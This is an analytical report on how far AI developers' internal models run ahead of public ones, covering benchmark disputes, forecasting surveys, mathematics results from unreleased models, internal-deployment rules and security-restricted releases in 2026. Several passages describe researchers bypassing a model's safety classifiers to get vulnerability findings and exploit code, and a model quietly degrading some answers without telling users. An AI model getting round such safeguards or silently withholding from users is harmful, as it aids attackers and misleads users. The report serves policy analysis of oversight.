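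OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model than o3, solved 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch AI got 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 post by an employee of the European AI Office, quotes Epoch AI as suggesting that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computing power. Epoch AI also noted that its own test covered the full problem set. OpenAI's score was about three times Epoch AI's for o3-mini and two and a half times for o3. Differences in testing can therefore produce a gap of this size without months of changes to the model between announcement and release.

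Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said OpenAI's results came from "drastically longer reasoning time" than users could get. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 later rose to 18.7%, closing more than half of the gap between 10% and 25%. The model, the problems or the budget could explain some of the remaining difference, but the published results do not show how much.

| Possible cause | ARC-AGI-1 (88% to 53%) | FrontierMath (25% to 10%) |
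|---|---|---|
| Smaller computing budget | At least 12 points | Probably large, amount unknown |
| Unanswered problems | Up to 7 points | Not reported |
| Training on the test's own material | Unknown | No evidence that it happened |
| Changed problem set | None | Unknown |
| Different model or product tuning | Unknown | Unknown |

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest ran its forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, with help from researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 respondents after filtering the data. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters submitted predictions before the o3 announcement and 275 after it.

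The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. The organisers recruited them through social media, a mailing list and personal networks. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reported that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

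Survey respondents predicted the best score by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems), RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution), Cybench (hacking competitions) and OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer).

Binksmith and colleagues charted the forecasts from before and after o3 for every question and reported that the later ones were generally more bullish. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI reported that the earlier median was about 30 points below the eventual result and the later one about 10 points above it. For the other benchmarks, the table assumes that the later group's median was higher. The overall median is then an upper limit on the earlier group's median and a lower limit on the later group's, because the median of two groups combined always lies between their separate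 medians.

| Benchmark | Best score known | Median before o3 | Median after o3 | Median of all | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | About 11% | About 51% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% or lower | 88% or higher | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 or lower | 1.1 or higher | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% or lower | 62% or higher | 62% | 82% |
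| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% or lower | 60% or higher | 60% | 72.6% |

The other questions were about OpenAI's own risk ratings, revenue and public opinion.

| Question | Median of all | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk rating to medium? | 60% likely | Yes |
| Will it raise its rating for model autonomy to medium? | 65% likely | Yes |
| Will it raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to high? | 30% likely | Yes |
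| Will it raise its rating for persuasion to high? | 40% likely | No result, as OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

### Did the preview help forecasters?

For FrontierMath, the preview clearly brought forecasts closer to the result. The typical error fell from about 30 points to about 10. OpenAI's score for o3 passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 made by people who forecast before the preview, and did so a year early. OpenAI already had a much stronger model in early December, but people forecasting then relied on the best public models, as the public had done before GPT-4.

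The overall median of 40% makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Epoch AI described it as very good because the result was 40.7%, but the earlier group's forecasts were far too low and the later group's were somewhat too high, so the errors largely cancelled out. A different mix of early and late respondents with the same opinions would have produced a worse forecast.

The later group may have been too high mainly because it started from the wrong score for o3. The survey gave that score as 24%, an estimate based on OpenAI's result and adjusted for cost, but Epoch AI's own tests gave lower scores.

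later group's expected gain = 51% − 24% = 27 points

forecast from Epoch AI's first o3 score = 10% + 27 = 37%

forecast from its highest o3 score = 18.7% + 27 ≈ 46%

Either forecast would have been closer to 40.7% than the group's 51% was. This assumes people would have expected the same gain from a lower starting point, which is uncertain. Still, it suggests that the later group judged the year's progress fairly well and was misled by a score OpenAI had obtained under unusually generous conditions.

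Professionals made the same mistake. The writer of Epoch AI's analysis had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and later blamed this partly on reading too much into o3. In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the highest answer available was "30% - 100%", which was too broad to be useful once o3 had come close to 30%. Manifold opened a second market with higher ranges, and at one point its traders gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 22 forecasters did better on a question of the same title, with an estimate of 42.4%, though that estimate may date from late in the year.

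On SWE-bench Verified, the preview may have made forecasts worse. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, and some respondents started from that score. But Binksmith and colleagues later excluded it because it took the best of five attempts at each problem. A working programmer usually can't run five attempts against the hidden tests and keep the one that passes. The best score that counted at the end of December was 62%, about 10 points lower. The overall median forecast was 7 points too high, and if the later group was the more bullish one, its median was too high by at least that much.

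However, forecasters could be too optimistic about SWE-bench without having seen o3's results. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra submitted her predictions on 13 December, a week before the announcement, and finished third. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the o3 announcement changed the outlook most.

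Cybench shows that a little-known result can have the opposite effect. The survey listed the best score as 35%, because the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% with o1. Respondents forecast 62% and the result was 82%, so adding the missing 10 points would still have left their forecasts too low. Epoch AI found that some respondents had also expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, for fear of scrutiny.

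The final ranking offers a rough test across all the questions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st of 413 overall and 8th among the 138 people who had forecast before o3. The top 41 therefore included 8 early forecasters and 33 late ones:

early forecasters in the top 41 = 8 ÷ 138 ≈ 6%

late forecasters in the top 41 = 33 ÷ 275 = 12%

People who forecast after the announcement were about twice as likely to finish near the top. If timing had made no difference, a split this uneven would have occurred only a few per cent of the time. But the ranking combines all the questions, and the later group's large advantage on FrontierMath could account for much of the difference in rank.

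The difference between the groups may have other causes, because respondents were not randomly assigned to forecast early or late. The o3 announcement may have drawn in people who were already excited about AI, or reminded busy experts to take part. Later respondents also had up to a month more of other news, and Willison counted many other model announcements that December. The organisers updated the scores shown in the survey several weeks after it opened, so some people may have reacted to the new figures without having followed the announcement.

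A difference in respondents' general optimism probably can't explain the change on its own. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath, but they did about as well on the benchmark questions overall as those who expected them later. An influx of optimists could have raised the median, but it is unlikely to have raised it from 11% to 51% in a few weeks, just after a laboratory had reported a score of 24%.

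The organisers could have measured the effect more reliably by asking the early respondents to forecast again in January and comparing each person's two forecasts. They could also check whether the two groups gave different answers on public concern about technology, since o3's test scores gave little reason to revise those answers. A large difference would suggest that the groups had different views to begin with.

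The survey also asked about something narrower than what most people wanted to learn from the preview. Respondents forecast the score an AI system would reach by the end of 2025, and o3 was good evidence about that, but poorer evidence about the mathematics that someone could do with a subscription in early 2025. When Glazer heard about the 25%, he expected o3 to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students that requires written proofs. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, by then available to the public, could not solve any recent olympiad problem as far as its author knew, although OpenAI had reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for the model. According to the post, this was mainly because FrontierMath requires a model to find the right number but not to prove anything.

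Glazer's expectation was a few months too early. AI models reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025, though none of them solved its sixth and hardest problem.

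## Results published from unreleased models, 2025 to 2026

The o3 preview was an early version of a product that OpenAI planned to sell. In 2025 and 2026, developers also published results from models that had no release date.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It earned 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The model worked under competition conditions, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. Three former medallists independently graded its proofs, which OpenAI published online. The Decoder also reported critics' objections that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's design, training data or costs.

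Google announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, whose solutions the Olympiad's coordinators had graded. On 1 August, Ultra subscribers got a faster variant that performed at bronze-medal level in Google's internal tests. Only a small group of mathematicians got the version that had won gold.

| System | Who could use it | Olympiad score, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
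| OpenAI's experimental model | OpenAI staff | 35 |
| Gemini Deep Think, gold-medal version | Google staff and selected mathematicians | 35 |
| Gemini Deep Think, released version | Ultra subscribers from 1 August | Bronze level (19 to 27) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The public | 13 |

The score of 13 was the best that MathArena, a group that tests public models on new competitions, found that July, but it understates what public models could do. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the problems if software made it repeatedly check and revise its own proofs. Part of the gap between 13 and 35 therefore came from how people ran the model.

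OpenAI said it would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5 came out 19 days after the Olympiad announcement, but it was a different model, as *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) pointed out that month. Even specialists confused the two. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) credited the gold medal to "a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 model", which could lead readers to think that ChatGPT subscribers had access to the model that won it.

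On 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which had also solved five of the six problems. This gave the public access to comparable ability, though few people had the hardware to run the model.

### From ten problems to 372

An olympiad problem has a known solution. In 2026 OpenAI turned its unreleased models on questions that nobody had answered.

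In February an internal OpenAI model attempted the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. In May another unreleased model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. By 1 August the company had added ten more results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

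The August results came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September. Their publication worked much like a product announcement, and subscribers could try the model about five weeks later.

In a much larger release on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from a model it had not released. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the same model had produced OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. One paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians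 had never before ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is "working to responsibly release the model" but gives no date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, but its launch post does not say whether Astra is the mathematics model, which may therefore still be unreleased.

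Anthropic and Google also reported mathematical advances, including one from an unreleased research model, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (September 2026).

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of finding short distances in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting this encryption because it should withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

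The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack does not break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

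The panel could reach that judgement within days and without access to the model because Anthropic had published machine-checked proofs. But the panel could not have estimated from four papers how many other schemes the model had tried to break.

### What outsiders can check

A proof is unusual evidence about an unreleased model because readers can verify it without knowing anything about its author. Anyone with the right training can check one of the 722 manuscripts for mistakes, but nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the o3 preview to confirm its scores.

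Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A person only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. For the result on the zeta function, that statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and an outsider has repeated the check. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for new mathematics.

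The rest need human readers, and some of the papers depend on others. For example, the 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new papers from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

Outsiders know much less about how often the models fail and what they cost to run.

| Results from OpenAI | Who chose the problems | Problems tried | Problems solved | Cost disclosed |
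|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | Competition organisers | 6 | 5 | None |
| Ten advances, August 2026 | OpenAI | Not disclosed | 10, in full or in part | About $2,000 in total |
| Manuscripts, October 2026 | OpenAI | About 4,000 | 372, in full or in part | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |

Of these, only the Olympiad had a fixed set of problems that OpenAI did not choose, so its success rate is the easiest to interpret. When the August results appeared, Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of the problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's Mastodon account, passed on a rumour that there had been about 500 attempts.

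Readers also disagreed about the cost. Willison understood OpenAI to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, but the statement that Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes gives roughly $2,000 for all ten. That is $200 a problem and covers only the successful searches. If the rumour is right and failures cost as much as successes, the real figure is much higher:

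cost per solved problem = $200 × (500 ÷ 10) = $10,000

In October OpenAI gave the number of attempts, which allows a better estimate of the cost per result. The model made progress on 9.3% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for an average result cost between $100 and $1,000. If an average failure cost the same, each of the 372 results took 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing instead of three. That comes to about $1,100 to $10,800, which is still cheap for an open problem in mathematics.

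The proofs establish a minimum for what the model can do in mathematics, but the success rate is weak evidence of its general ability. OpenAI has not shown how it picked the 4,000 problems, and a set with more easy ones would have produced a higher rate. It published prompts for only ten of the proofs. The papers also do not show how well the model writes software, follows instructions or avoids inventing facts in ordinary conversation.

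A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked laboratories to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. It had also asked them to stop testing hard problems on private models, warning of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on the group's advice. It followed the first request in part and rejected the second, arguing that it needs to evaluate internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists.

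### What counts as an internal model

These publications report results from unreleased models, which are not necessarily in use inside the company. Three papers from 2026 differ on when an unreleased model counts as being in internal use.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system must already be doing useful work, which excludes models still in development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* does not require exclusive use. Its test is whether a model performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* uses the term for many arrangements, in which the developer's exclusive access can be temporary or permanent.

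| Case | Unreleased? | Internal deployment, by exclusive use? | Internal deployment, by privileged tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that has only attempted olympiad problems | Yes | Probably not, as it is still under test | No |
| An unfinished model that staff use to write training code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model on public sale that staff also use to write training code | No | No | Yes |

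The exclusive-use definition suits a comparison of the internal and public frontiers because it covers only models the public cannot use. A regulator worried about how a model could affect its successors is better served by the privileged-task definition, since a flawed model can corrupt training data whether or not customers also use it.

Companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally. These versions comply with any request, and companies may connect them to private code and let them start training runs. A company's staff can therefore get more out of a model than its customers do, even when both use the same model on the same day.

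### How far ahead are the internal models?

Developers have published only scattered dates. OpenAI had GPT-4 for more than six months before announcing it. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. He did not say which of the model's two versions he meant, or whether he was counting from the main training run or the end of post-training.

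| Capability or model | Internal date | Public date | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training, January to April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | About 2 to 5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Training, January to April 2024 | 22 October 2024 | About 6 to 9 months |
| Olympiad gold | Announcement, 19 July 2025 | 27 November 2025 (DeepSeek's weights) | 131 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Results out by 1 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 | At least 34 days |

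These figures measure different things. Counting from training overstates how long staff had a useful model, because the model still needed post-training, while counting from a published result understates it, because the company had the model before writing up the result. The Olympiad figure compares two companies, and it would be close to zero if Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra software is accepted as an equal.

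The date when staff began using a model would be more informative, but recent system cards mention such use without giving one. Anthropic wrote that staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on internal deployment that takes up less than a page, according to the table of contents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found little about internal use in the next card except that OpenAI had applied controls similar to those for customers. That card calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first "externally released" model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached it earlier.

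Companies occasionally publish scores for a released model alongside those for an unreleased one. On 3 November OpenAI published results on BenchCAD 2.0, an engineering benchmark that includes reconstructing mechanical parts in 3D. The public GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.594, and a "newer internal model" averaged 0.875. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026) reported that some Codex users had seen the label "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage records since 31 October, although the menu offered only GPT-6 Astra. About a fifth of one account's requests carried the new label. If the records were accurate, those customers were using an unannounced model without knowing it, as Bing's users had with GPT-4. It may have been the same internal model that OpenAI tested on BenchCAD 2.0. If so, the large difference in scores corresponded to a lead of only a few weeks.

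### Does competition keep the lead short?

Companies that hold models back lose sales to those that don't. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive" and that people overestimate the chances of secrecy, because laboratories must raise billions of dollars a year and show growing revenue.

That argument is weaker for a model that speeds up research than for one whose value lies mainly in what customers will pay. Another participant suggested that $100,000 of computing could be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries if a company used it internally. Processors that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time, and selling the model would speed up competitors' research too. AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that Google already had an internal coding assistant, trained on its own data, that it did not sell.

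Competition also constrains the leading company less than it seems to, because the company can keep its customers by offering something only a little better than its rivals' products and hold back the rest. Competitive pressure is therefore likely to keep the lead short while several companies are close together, and to do less if one pulls ahead.

In 2026, rival laboratories were publishing comparable results, and OpenAI began selling Astra about five weeks after showing what it could do. There is no clear evidence that the time between announcement and release had been growing up to then.

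### A lead in months and a lead in capability

A constant delay can still hide a growing difference in ability. AI Frontiers cites METR's finding that the length of software task a model can complete about half the time had been doubling roughly every seven months. GPT-5 could manage tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. If progress follows that pattern, the lead in capability depends on both the delay and the doubling time:

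internal task length = public task length × 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to a public model that can handle two-hour tasks.

| Lead | Internal task length, doubling every 7 months | Internal task length, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 4 months | 3.0 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 6 months | 3.6 hours | 6.6 hours |

When progress doubles in speed, a company has to halve its release delay to keep the public equally far behind. If it only cuts the delay from six months to four, the public falls further behind, with the internal model handling 4.4-hour tasks instead of 3.6-hour ones. People who look only at release dates would wrongly conclude that public models were catching up with internal ones.

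Keeping a model internal could itself cause the acceleration. If the unreleased model helps its developer build the next one faster, the developer's internal models improve more quickly while the public waits. A delay that would be harmless for a model that writes slightly better emails would then be important for one that does AI research.

The calculation assumes that the public and internal models improve along the same curve, which may not be true. The October model far exceeded public expectations in mathematics, but its proofs are not evidence that it was equally far ahead at customer service.

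### What researchers expect

In their interview study, Field and colleagues asked about this kind of model, which they defined broadly as a system able to contribute meaningfully to the development of frontier models. Ten participants expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would depend on the company.

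Twenty-five of the 182 researchers invited gave interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits.

Participants' reasons for secrecy included protecting a competitive advantage (12 interviews), limited computing power (ten) and security (six). But participants in ten interviews mentioned financial pressure to release. Participants in seven raised the possibility of government intervention, which one imagined as an FBI raid.

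With only 20 answers, the share expecting secrecy could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, even if the participants had been a random sample of AI researchers. They were not a random sample. About one in seven of those invited took part, and many were recruited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through other participants' recommendations, so people who take the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories behind these figures. The study's abstract reports that 17 of 25 participants expected advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. That is a weaker claim about a wider group of systems, so the two results are not directly comparable.

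In November 2026 OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra, although the model met OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement. That counts against the strictest version of the forecast, that companies will withhold any model capable of helping with AI research. It fits one participant's prediction that companies would sell weaker models and keep the best ones, since OpenAI has not said what unreleased models it has.

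### What companies must disclose

Lawmakers wrote most AI rules with released products in mind. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | What they ask about internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 15 days | No independent verification |
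| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 72 hours | Companies must register, but not their internal models |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A detailed report when a company puts a model on the market | Unclear whether the Act covers a model that never reaches the market |
| A federal bill, introduced in September 2025 | Regulators could request code, data and weights | Enforcement only after external release |

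The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which suggests that internal deployment counts. But it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and a company could argue that this exemption applies to a model that only helps its researchers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* describes the question as still open. For models that do reach the market, the code asks developers to describe how they have used them, including in building other models, but this information arrives shortly before general availability.

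According to that account, none of these rules requires a company to tell the public that it has a stronger model than the one it sells. California's summaries go to the state and concern catastrophic risk, so a company need not include a model in them just because the model could prove hundreds of theorems.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report benchmark scores for internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Companies would also explain how those models relate to public ones and what share of internal computing the models use. The paper acknowledges that such figures could reveal a company's strategy or push rivals to go faster, and suggests giving the sensitive ones only to auditors and regulators. A report every 90 days would go out of date quickly. If the length of task that models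 can handle doubled every three and a half months, it would grow by about 80% between reports.

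## Releases restricted for security reasons in 2026

By 2026 the strongest models were good enough at breaking into computers that security became a common reason for limiting who could use them. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, arguing that wide access would help people do harm, as OpenAI had argued about GPT-2 in 2019. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a newer model three days after its release, then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6.

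### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the public first heard of the model through a data leak in March. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, and offered it only through a new programme, Project Glasswing. The members were cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

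Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, it released two versions of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. They differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

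An Anthropic product manager, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its guardrails. Other motives are possible. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier, and some observers suspected that it was emphasizing danger to advertise the model's power. Cost may also have mattered, since Fable 5's price was less than half that of Mythos Preview. Even so, Anthropic was unsure it had enough computing power for Fable 5 and planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks.

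The 63-day gap applies to Fable 5's abilities in programming, research and office work. Hacking, the ability that had alarmed people in April, was still not generally available. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, at least when testers did not try to evade the classifiers.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic at first also weakened Fable 5's answers to questions about building advanced AI and did not tell users. Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic quickly changed the policy to notify users. Until then, a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the restriction had caused it, and might have underrated the model.

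### The withdrawal

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

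The department acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

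Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that recalling a model over such a narrow bypass would essentially stop new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

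On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

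| Counting from | Days to first availability, 9 June | Days to lasting availability, 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February | 105 | 127 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 63 | 85 |
| Announcement of Fable 5, 9 June | 0 | 22 |

The middle row best describes how long the public waited for a model of this class. Mythos Preview never reached general availability because Anthropic replaced it, and Fable 5 was generally available the day it launched, 9 June. A forecaster who recorded only that date would have missed the later 19 days when nobody could use Fable 5.

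Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The public version was therefore slightly more restricted in July than in June, although the underlying model was the same.

Subscribers also got less time with Fable 5 than Anthropic had promised. Their plans were supposed to include the model for 14 days, from 9 to 22 June. They had it for parts of four days before the withdrawal and for another seven days from 1 July, when they could use only half of their weekly limit on it. After that they had to buy credits to use it. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait beyond 1 July for the model.

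Anthropic gained a fragile truce with the government in return for its cooperation, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The company promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.

### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon

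OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch that day but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The model became generally available on 9 July, 13 days later.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the first users as trusted partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* described a larger role for government officials, who had approved each of the about 20 companies with access. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected such tight limits.

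In the post announcing the preview, OpenAI said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and people defending computer systems. OpenAI had agreed to it as the quickest way to a wide release while the administration worked out a repeatable process.

Google began offering Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October and extended access to subscribers to its most expensive plan before the end of that month. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The gap was at most three days for subscribers to the top plan and 13 days for most other users.

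| Model | First outside users | Who chose them | General availability | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Anthropic | Never, but Fable 5 on 9 June | 63 to Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Anthropic, then with government approval from 26 June | None planned | Open |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | OpenAI, with government approval | 9 July | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | Google | 10 November | Up to 3 on the top plan, 13 for others |

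Most users waited equally long for GPT-5.6 and Carbon, but the delays may have had different causes. OpenAI said the government was the reason for its preview. Carbon's preview could have been meant to find faults or ration processors, since companies have used limited previews for both since long before 2026.

### The executive order of 2 June

Not long before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump signed an order that was supposed to make cooperation between AI developers and the government voluntary. He had postponed an earlier signing over concerns that a similar policy could cost the country its technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

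The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

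Government access can last up to 30 days. News reports, including PBS's, described this as a month before public release, but under the order it comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait through both periods:

wait after the government gets access = government testing (up to 30 days) + trusted partners' head start (no limit)

The first period can come before any announcement, so it would not count towards the gap between announcement and general availability. Axios reported that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before 26 June. Officials therefore knew of the model roughly six weeks before the public could use it, while the measured gap was 13 days. If this becomes routine, announcement gaps could shrink while publicly available models fall further behind those developers have internally.

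### The argument over licensing

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit system for releasing AI models, but critics argued that the government had created such a system anyway.

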